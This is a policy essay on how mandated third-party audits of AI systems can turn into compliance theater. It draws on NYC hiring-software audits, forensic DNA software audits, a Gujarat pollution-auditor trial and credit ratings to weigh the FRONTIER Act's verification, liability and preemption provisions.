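Even a tester with full legal access to a model can produce a worthless report if they have a reason not to look hard for problems. Critics call this compliance theater, activity that satisfies the wording of a rule without reducing the risk the rule targets. They also warn of audit washing, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make a flawed system look trustworthy.

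Worries about compliance theater predate AI. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) recounts Michael Power's argument that a financial audit is a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. That comfort can be useful, because regular and open procedures can help parties with competing interests trust each other. But Mökander also cites research on how safety audits can become box-ticking exercises that waste resources and create a false sense of security, making accidents more likely.

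A sound audit requirement can become a formality in several ways. If the developer picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has to think about being hired again. If the standard is vague, a weak audit can meet it. A tester without enough staff will tend to read summaries and run the quickest tests. And if there is no penalty for a bad finding, the developer can publish it, promise to improve and continue as before.

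An auditor who wants to keep a client can favor it without taking a bribe, by choosing the easier of two tests, accepting a plausible explanation or wording a criticism mildly. The auditor could defend each of these choices if challenged. For this reason Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, reserve the term "third-party audit" for work by people who have no contract with the developer. They call hired firms second-party auditors and think these firms risk audit washing by catering to their clients. By that definition, the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act would be second-party auditors, despite being called independent.

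### New York City's audits of hiring software

The most closely studied audit mandate for AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

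The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this rule of thumb doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum.

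For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The investigators could not conclude that the some 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because it applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies using identical software could reach opposite answers, depending on how much weight they say they give its scores. A company with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be withholding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

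Employers also had some reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published audit that shows a disparity could help someone bring a discrimination case worth far more. Enforcement depended on complaints from applicants, who would rarely know whether the law covered the software that had scored them. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

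Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for audits for *Auditing the Audits* because the city keeps no public collection of them. They read the 44 reports they had found by early November 2024, which contained 116 audits and covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports for 2023 to a report for 2024, even though the law requires a new audit every year.

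Many of the audits provided little information about the tools. The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful analysis, and 16% of the reports were based on such data. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can rely on an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers whose reports appeared to repeat the same underlying results.

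Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios they could examine might really have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. A reader could therefore conclude little from a reported ratio above 0.8, though neither figure shows that the tools discriminate.

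One auditor nonetheless declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm that reported any failure. This is close to a textbook case of audit washing, though the researchers could see only the audits that companies had chosen to post.

Fifty-three percent of the audits did report an unfavorable result, with at least one ratio below 0.8. But the law did not require anyone to correct the disparity, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it when they wrote.

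The city's rules also left much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors complained of trouble getting the data they needed. This is partly because the law binds employers, most of whom lease their software, and neither employers nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data.

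A frontier AI law would avoid some of these faults. The companies are few and well known, and they hold the training data themselves. Coverage under the FRONTIER Act depends on computing power, revenue and spending, so a developer could not escape the law by describing its product differently. Large developers would also have to file an annual statement with the Commerce Department. The department would publish a list of filers, so outsiders could notice a missing name. Null compliance therefore seems much less likely.

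The vagueness carries over more easily, because the annual auditor checks a developer against the developer's own safety framework. Federal rules would set minimum contents for that framework, but a developer can easily keep a loosely worded promise. Two competent IVOs could also honestly disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, so the developer could hire the more lenient one.

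### DNA software audits that comply and fall short

A more detailed standard may not help if its verbs are weak. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies a 2020 standard for checking probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to estimate how strongly the DNA in a crime-scene sample points to a particular person. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in real cases, and the paper treats these tests as audits.

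They found five public reports, totaling more than 280 pages, all on a product called STRmix. Its makers say that 91 US laboratories use it, so most of the reports that must exist are not in the public repository. All five audits complied when the researchers read each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed. But the audits fell short of the standard's own stated goals at every stage, from choosing what to test to reporting the results.

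For example, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in a mixed sample and enter that number into the software, and a wrong estimate can badly distort the result. The standard is meant to test the software together with its user, but two laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. The audit also recorded several false negatives. According to the audit, a trained analyst would notice the odd output and run the software again, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do this.

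Jin and colleagues also found signs that the software's developer had carried out some of the audits in part or in full. Two of the reports, for example, carried the developer's copyright notice. Audits under the standard were meant to set limits on the software's use wherever it failed, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits.

The researchers trace much of this to undefined terms and to requirements that a laboratory "address" or "consider" a subject, which it can satisfy with a paragraph of discussion and little or no testing. Only one of the five reports claims to follow the standard, and three predate it, so the study is better evidence of what the wording permits than of how laboratories responded to it. This is still useful to someone drafting a bill, because a company's lawyers will also look for the most lenient reading.

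The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's framework to include "information relating to how" the developer sets risk thresholds, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. A company could meet that requirement by accurately describing a poor method. The Commerce Department's rules could require more, and it will matter a great deal whether they specify particular tests and minimum amounts of work.

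### The Gujarat trial

The New York and genotyping studies describe weak audits but cannot show which changes would improve them. The best evidence on that comes from a randomized trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors needed the regulator's accreditation, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and left about half under the usual system. For the others they made several changes at once:

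- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent staff to repeat a random selection of the readings, a practice called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

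Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The reform also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making the largest cuts.

This strongly supports the objection that a developer should not choose and pay its own examiner. It is also strong evidence that required audits need not be theater, since the same legal requirement worked much better once the auditors' incentives changed.

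The result may not fully carry over to AI. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A law that adopted only one of them might get much less than the full effect. Pollution is also far easier to check than AI risk, because a second team can measure the same chimney, while there is no agreed way to determine whether a frontier model is dangerous. And the regulator in Gujarat could close a plant or cut off its utilities, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest reading.

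### CAISI's budget

A government tester avoids the problem of clients choosing their own auditors, but it needs enough money to do the work. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, calls this too little to assess models systematically, and recommends at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, and the original draft of the Great American AI Act proposed the same amount, so the complaint is not partisan.

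The critic Dave Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 37 people and leave nothing for computing power. CAISI can hire more people than that because government salaries are much lower, but it has to persuade them to accept the lower pay. A company enters the FRONTIER Act's top size class only after spending at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The $100 million request is about 3% of average annual spending at that threshold.

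Lack of money can unintentionally turn a mandate into theater. An agency with too few testers may run a standard set of questions, accept the developer's own results, or miss a deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, a missed deadline would free the developer to release the model. The official record would still show a working federal testing program.

Having private IVOs do the testing would reduce this burden but not remove it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to vet each applicant's methods, review reports of serious incidents, rule on disputed redactions within 30 days and revise its framework rules as needed after a yearly review. The bill lets the department charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the registration list, and it names no source of money for the rest. If the department cannot evaluate the IVOs' reports critically, it would have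 trouble telling a good IVO from a bad one.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and said that Anthropic would start at once, without waiting for other companies or a law.

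Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. The government requires banks to admit supervisors and heavily fines banks that obstruct them, but evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be very independent if investors in AI companies funded them, and that if they earned a fifth as much as equally skilled employees at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He expects either a revolving door or a badly outmatched team, and likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited and which collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

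Anthropic has since done part of what Amodei promised. In October it took in the six METR staff, and it had no veto over their risk analysis. In November METR criticized Anthropic's August report. Whether or not the embedded staff contributed to that criticism, METR does not look like a captured auditor so far.

Still, two months of good behavior is a weak test of Karpf's objection, which is mainly about what happens when an evaluator's findings become damaging to the company. Anthropic granted the access and could end it without being fined by any agency. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. A statute could fix the lack of authority by requiring companies to give access and penalizing them for withdrawing it.

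However, the Enron example suggests that a legal duty would not be enough. US securities law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, but Arthur Andersen, the auditor Enron hired and paid, still failed. Andersen's position was closer to that of an IVO than to that of METR's staff. The example therefore supports Karpf's worry about capture better than it supports government compulsion as the cure.

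It is hard to keep evaluators from moving to jobs with developers. Anthropic's policy framework suggests cooling-off periods, during which a former evaluator could not work for a developer. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they would also make evaluation, which already pays less than working for a developer, less attractive to the most qualified people. A law that imposes cooling-off periods probably needs to fund higher salaries for evaluators as well.

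### Comparing the proposed remedies with the trial

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework include measures to keep examiners honest. The bill sets different rules for the annual compliance auditor and the IVO.

| | Gujarat trial | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act: IVO | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Random assignment | The developer | The developer, from licensed organizations | The developer; random assignment suggested, especially for high-stakes cases |
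| Who pays | Central pool | The developer | The developer | Open; government or pooled funding suggested |
| Link between pay and findings | Fixed fee, later tied to accuracy | Pay may not depend on results | No express ban; conflict-of-interest rules to follow | Disclosure of funding and pay suggested |
| Who checks the examiner's work | Independent staff, at random | No routine check | Commerce Department may order a repeat | Agency could rate evaluators |
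| Cost of a bad audit to the examiner | Lower pay in the second year | None specified | Loss of license | Lower rating; agency may find the evaluation inadequate |

The ban on result-dependent pay would stop a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has much the same incentive without a bonus. A developer could obey the ban and still replace an auditor it found too strict. The bill also forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but that does not address repeat business either. For IVOs, the bill leaves these matters to rules that the Commerce Department has yet to write.

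Licensing would keep out unqualified firms, since the department would have to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. But Gujarat's auditors were accredited too, and they still reported false readings. It is also hard to see how an IVO can be fully independent of the industry when only a few large companies would be required to hire one. An IVO with two clients would lose half its business if one of them left.

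The power to revoke a license is more promising, because it gives the IVO a reason to be strict. The department must revoke the license if models the IVO has verified turn out not to meet the bill's risk standard. An IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to carry it out. An assessor with doubts about a model would therefore be safer writing them down. This may lead IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, but that seems less dangerous than leaving real problems unreported.

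Revocation depends on someone discovering the failure, though, and the bill provides no random checks. The department's power to order a repeat assessment is the closest either proposal comes to a back-check. The bill does not require a different IVO to carry out the repeat, and an IVO repeating its own work has an interest in getting the same answer. The department might also hesitate to revoke the license of one of only two or three IVOs, since its clients would have few alternatives. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misstates a finding, and it shields IVOs from most lawsuits, so losing the license is the main penalty they face.

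The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the market for IVOs. The GAO would count them, judge their capacity and independence, and recommend changes in the law. These reports could expose a captured market, but the GAO would not check whether individual assessments were right. The first report is due within a year of enactment, probably before any developer has to have an IVO in place, so Congress might not get useful evidence until the second or third.

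Anthropic's suggestions come closer to what worked in Gujarat. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping," in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that highly rated evaluators could be assigned at random and paid through government funding or a common industry fund. Together these measures would remove the developer's control over the choice of evaluator and the fee. But they are options in a policy paper, and a legislature could adopt the framework's basic duty to hire an evaluator without adopting any of them.

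The proposed ratings are weaker than back-checks. Anthropic gives "rigor of public reasoning" as an example of what an agency could rate. Such a rating would reward a well-argued report, whereas the Gujarat researchers measured whether the report was true. An agency cannot repeat an evaluator's overall judgment of risk the way a second team can repeat a pollution reading. But it could rerun a random selection of the tests, compare the evaluator's account with the original transcripts, and ask whether the evaluator had seen the developer's own unfavorable results. Those checks would catch carelessness and dishonesty, though not every error of judgment.

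Random assignment would also work differently with so few participants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. There are about five frontier labs and a handful of organizations able to examine them, so the agency might be choosing at random among only two or three evaluators. Frequent changes would waste what an evaluator had learned about a company's systems. As a compromise, the agency could assign each evaluator for several years and let the developer object only on grounds such as a conflict of interest. This would prevent the developer from dismissing a strict evaluator or rewarding a lenient one.

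As written, the FRONTIER Act has the company under examination choose and pay its own IVO. Sexton sees the same weakness and warns that IVOs could become "rubber stamps for industry" if Congress designs the system poorly. The department could tighten the conflict-of-interest rules on its own authority, but assigning IVOs would probably take an amendment because the bill requires each developer to "retain" one. Congress could fix the payment problem fairly simply by extending the fee that already funds the registration list and having the department pay the IVOs from it. The same question about who chooses and pays applies to the outside auditors that companies have promised under the White House Accord.

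Changing who chooses and pays the auditors would make honest reports more likely, but Gujarat's plants also knew that the regulator could shut them down. The FRONTIER Act would lack a comparable threat short of imminent catastrophe unless the Commerce Department writes strong rules on corrective action. Without such rules, better auditors might produce more accurate reports about models that stay on the market unchanged.

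## What a passed test lets a developer claim

A developer whose model has passed an official test can use the result in ways the testers never intended, such as quoting it in a sales pitch to a hospital or showing it to a jury after an accident. Critics object that the government would be lending its reputation to a finding that may be inconclusive. None of the four US proposals creates a certificate of safety, but a favorable report from CAISI or a licensed IVO could serve as one.

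The Institute for Security and Technology sees a version of this problem in OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop its test methods with the companies. The Institute argues that if the companies end up setting the standards, CAISI "lends the credibility of government judgment" to what the industry prefers. The Institute would rather have a more modest body without that authority.

### Company statements and buyers' rules

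The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer from knowingly giving a false impression in the transparency report it publishes with a new model. That rule doesn't cover advertising or the "high-level summary" of each IVO report, which the developer publishes on its own website. The developer must also post a redacted copy of the report, so a careful reader could compare the two, but most customers will probably see only the summary or a sentence from it. Consumer protection law already prohibits deceptive claims, but "assessed by a federally licensed organization" would be true. Anthropic proposes a wider ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations.

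Securities law has a more direct solution. Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids anyone to tell investors that registration means the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved an offering or found its documents accurate. An AI bill could likewise forbid developers to describe an evaluation as government approval, but the FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

Purchasing rules can give a result more weight than advertising does. OpenAI has proposed barring federal use of unevaluated frontier systems, which would make evaluation a condition of selling them to the government. If the rule requires only that an evaluation took place, a system with a bad result would still qualify. The FRONTIER Act sets no federal purchasing rule but leaves states free to write their own for state agencies, and private buyers could copy them. Buyers would learn much more from the full report and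 its stated limits than from confirmation that an evaluation took place.

### Credit ratings before 2008

When other rules depend on a private assessor's opinion, people can need a favorable opinion whether or not they believe it. This happened to many investors with credit ratings, in which private agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936 a federal regulator barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC tied brokers' capital requirements to the grades of "nationally recognized" agencies, and later rules largely limited money-market funds to highly rated debt.

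The rating agencies went on to give top grades to huge numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, reported in January 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The commission's majority concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies" and noted that some investors had been required to use their ratings. In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress had already told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules.

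The parallel with credit ratings is only partial, because none of the US proposals would make private companies rely on an AI evaluation. But dependence on credit ratings grew over decades, as one regulator after another found it convenient to use existing grades. Insurance, banking and hospital regulators could write an AI evaluation into their rules in the same way, without Congress ever deciding that it was reliable enough.

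### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The 737 MAX is an awkward case for that comparison, because the FAA tested and certified it before two of the planes crashed.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted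 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the software.

In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee partly blamed the FAA, citing, among other things, its reliance on Boeing employees for certification work. They considered the system fundamentally flawed because an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice within five months.

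Certification may also have slowed the response. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after the second crash, later than many foreign regulators did.

Air travel has become extremely safe under this kind of certification, so one failure is a poor argument against aviation-style testing. But it shows that a regulator with the power to block a product can still miss the dangerous part, especially when the manufacturer controls what the regulator is told about changes. An AI developer that keeps adjusting a model during its evaluation would put testers in a similar position. The FAA's certificate did not give Boeing immunity, however. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under its agreement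 with the Justice Department and accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in Ethiopia.

### What a court might make of a favorable report

US courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but not as proof. A jury can still find that a careful company would have done more. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if it met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that allegedly caused the harm. An injured person can rebut this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate.

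Federal approval can even stop a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked state-law claims over the design of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after a full review, because the governing statute barred states from adding requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that the agency had cleared only as equivalent to one already on sale. According to the Court's opinions, a full review took an average of 1,200 hours and the quicker clearance about 20. If Congress blocked lawsuits over evaluated AI models, it would give today's tests the legal effect of a full review, which they cannot yet support.

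Nothing in the FRONTIER Act's nine sections gives developers immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption that they took reasonable care. The closest provision is an exception for good-faith, reasonable mistakes in transparency reports, which applies only to the bill's own ban on false statements. Section 8 makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from other parts of the government but not from lawsuits by people they injure.

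However, the bill does not specify how much weight a court should give a favorable IVO report. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same gap in OpenAI's paper.

This could matter a good deal, because the IVO and the jury answer similar questions. Under the bill, the IVO decides whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. In a negligence case, the jury usually decides whether the company skipped a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. A model could meet the bill's standard because its benefits are enormous, yet lack a cheap filter that would have prevented the accident. A defense lawyer would have a strong incentive to blur the difference. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that an IVO's finding does not decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

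IVO reports could also help injured people. If an IVO recommended a correction and the developer declined to make it, the plaintiff's lawyer would have a dated warning to show the jury. The bill requires both the IVO and the developer to keep unredacted reports for at least five years.

### Safe harbors

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer might have to do little to gain legal protection. The bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These harms include death or serious injury to 100 or more people. A developer could also meet the publishing requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules, or by entering an agreement with a federal agency on specified terms. Depending on those terms, a testing agreement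 with CAISI might be enough, regardless of the test results.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the company's state of mind.

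In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the safe harbor and had only been silent about it, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record.

Anthropic's framework would rule out such a bargain, because compliance with a federal regime would not in itself confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. This is a good legal answer, but a jury could still hear about a favorable evaluation, and buyers could still rely on one.

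### Preemption of state rules

A federal result also carries more weight if no state can require another assessment. The FRONTIER Act bars new state obligations on the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting, so a state could not require its own audit or outside certification before release.

States would keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims appear to survive. States could also regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. It is less clear whether a state could make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The exception for general laws would not cover such a law because it would target AI developers, but liability for harm is not among the subjects the bill preempts. The law would probably stand, after some litigation.

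Supporters of the bill describe its effect on existing state laws differently. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation writes that it would take precedence over new state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which suggests the sponsors mean to displace laws already passed.

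King considers the clause well scoped. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws on model development more generally, and the sponsors narrowed it after more than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected. But Brad Carson, president of the policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that loose drafting could extend the clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers from AI. He also objects that the clause has no expiry date. If the federal assessments turned out to be weak, states could not require better ones until Congress acted.

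### Immunity for the assessor

Although the FRONTIER Act does not shield developers from lawsuits, it gives IVOs broad immunity. Nobody can sue a licensed IVO under federal or state law for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materializes from a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by "willful misconduct." The bill takes its definition of that term from the federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments. Roughly, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

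The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, could not begin until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. If the IVO had met its obligations and followed the department's rules and recommendations, its conduct would not count as willful misconduct.

The exception does not cover property damage. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in losses. If an IVO knowingly approved a model that later caused such an attack, and nobody was hurt, the affected businesses could not recover anything from the IVO, though they could still sue the developer. The annual compliance auditors do not have this immunity, and the bill doesn't specify whether an IVO's subcontractors do.

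IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the June discussion draft already contained a liability shield for IVOs, but the sponsors' section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act omits it.

A good argument for some protection is that an IVO might have only two or three clients and could not pay, or perhaps even insure against, a billion-dollar claim. The rating agencies' response to losing similar protection in 2010 supports this. An SEC rule had long exempted them from liability as experts for ratings quoted in official offering documents. When the Dodd-Frank Act repealed the exemption, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Rules for asset-backed securities required issuers to disclose the ratings, so new public offerings of these securities stalled, and the SEC's staff quickly allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

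Fathom, which advocates independent verification, notes that the government can revoke the license of an IVO whose work "does not hold up in the field," but revoking a license does not compensate anyone. Congress could protect IVOs more narrowly by capping damages, requiring insurance, or limiting the immunity to honest mistakes. At a minimum, immunity seems hard to justify for an IVO that lies about a model.

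### When a pass does more harm than good

A simple calculation shows how far extra trust could cancel out the benefit of testing. Suppose that a dangerous model causes harm in proportion to its use, that a pass multiplies that use by *k*, and that developers do not change their safeguards. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags.

If a test catches a share *s* of dangerous models, the government holds back every model it flags, and people use the dangerous models that pass *k* times as much as they otherwise would, expected harm is *k*(1 − *s*) times what it would have been without testing. Testing therefore increases harm only if *k* is greater than 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 if the test catches 50% of dangerous models and 10 if it catches 90%. This threshold doesn't depend on what share of models are dangerous.

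If developers release flagged models anyway, and people use them as before, expected harm is *s* + *k*(1 − *s*) times the original level. Expected harm therefore rises whenever *k* is above 1, unless the test is perfect (*s* = 1). The last two columns assume that a pass raises use by 50%.

| Sensitivity | Flagged models held back: *k* above which harm rises | Flagged models released, use unchanged | Flagged models released, use halved |
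|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1.05 | Harm up about 48% | Harm up 45% |
| 50% | 2 | Harm up 25% | No change |
| 90% | 10 | Harm up 5% | Harm down 40% |

S. 2938, OpenAI's plan and the FRONTIER Act's ordinary procedure all let a developer release a model after a bad test result. Under such rules, testing reduces harm only if a bad result leads customers to use the model less or the developer to fix it. S. 2938 is the weakest of the three because it doesn't require the Energy Department to publish its findings, and customers can't react to findings they don't see.

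Sexton complains that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Adding that decision would move the law from the right-hand columns to the second one. Official approval would also be a stronger endorsement than a published report, so *k* would probably rise. But at 50% sensitivity, a pass would have to more than double a model's use before the testing did net harm.

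Nobody has measured *k* for AI models. Use seems unlikely to double for a chatbot that is already popular with the public. Doubling is much more plausible among hospitals, banks or power companies that have been waiting for official reassurance, because their use could start from almost nothing. Holding back flagged models also sends their customers to the models that passed, but this raises *k* only slightly. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 905 pass at 50% sensitivity, so spreading the same total use evenly among them gives a *k* of about 1.1.

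Both assumptions are rough. If one terrorist with a biological weapon caused most of a model's harm, thousands of extra office workers would add little to it, and *k* would matter less than the formula suggests. But people may also check a model's work less carefully after a pass. If use rose by half and this carelessness raised the harm per use by 40%, the effect would be the same as a *k* of 2.1. Safeguards can also change, since a developer might fix a flaw the testers found or spend less on safety once it has a pass.

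### Stating limits and withdrawing findings

One way to keep *k* low is to tell people how little a pass proves. The FRONTIER Act helps by requiring IVOs to state the limits on their access and to send a supplemental report when a favorable finding no longer holds. The government's suspension of Fable 5 after earlier safety evaluations suggests that some mechanism like this is essential.

But the bill requires publication only of the regular assessment reports, not the supplemental ones, and it exempts IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the supplemental report, but customers might keep relying on the old finding until the next regular report, which could come up to six months later and which the developer then has 30 days to post. An easy fix is to require the developer to publish the withdrawal within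 days, as prominently as the original finding, with redactions if necessary.

Supporters of a mandate also point out that developers already make reassuring claims, and without required testing the public has to take their word for it. This is probably their best reply, because it changes what *k* should be compared with. Customers' present trust rests partly on safety reports that the developers wrote themselves, and a candid outside report could reduce that trust. In its October review, for example, METR agreed that the risk was low but called Anthropic's case for it inadequate. A customer who read that review would probably be more cautious than one who had read only Anthropic's report. A mandate could have this effect only if the public saw the assessor's reservations along with the conclusion.

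## The burden on smaller developers and the gain to incumbents

A testing law could work exactly as its sponsors hope and still be bad for competition. Critics usually combine two complaints. The first is that a fixed evaluation cost takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. Anyone can check this against the thresholds in a bill. The second is that large developers ask for these laws because the laws hurt smaller rivals. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the companies it is meant to control, and it is much harder to prove.

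Whether a law burdens smaller developers is a separate question from why incumbents support it. A company might sincerely want a safety law that happens to burden its rivals, or support one for selfish reasons even though the law's exemptions protect those rivals.

### Who has asked for these laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Critics concluded that OpenAI, the best-known company in the field, wanted to make it harder for others to enter. Altman said at the same hearing that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous," so if OpenAI had supported licensing to shut out rivals, it had dropped that plan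 by then.

California's SB 1047 is harder to explain as regulatory capture. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Venture capital firms argued that it would hurt startups, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it too. Anthropic criticized the early version, then wrote in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, arguing in part that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

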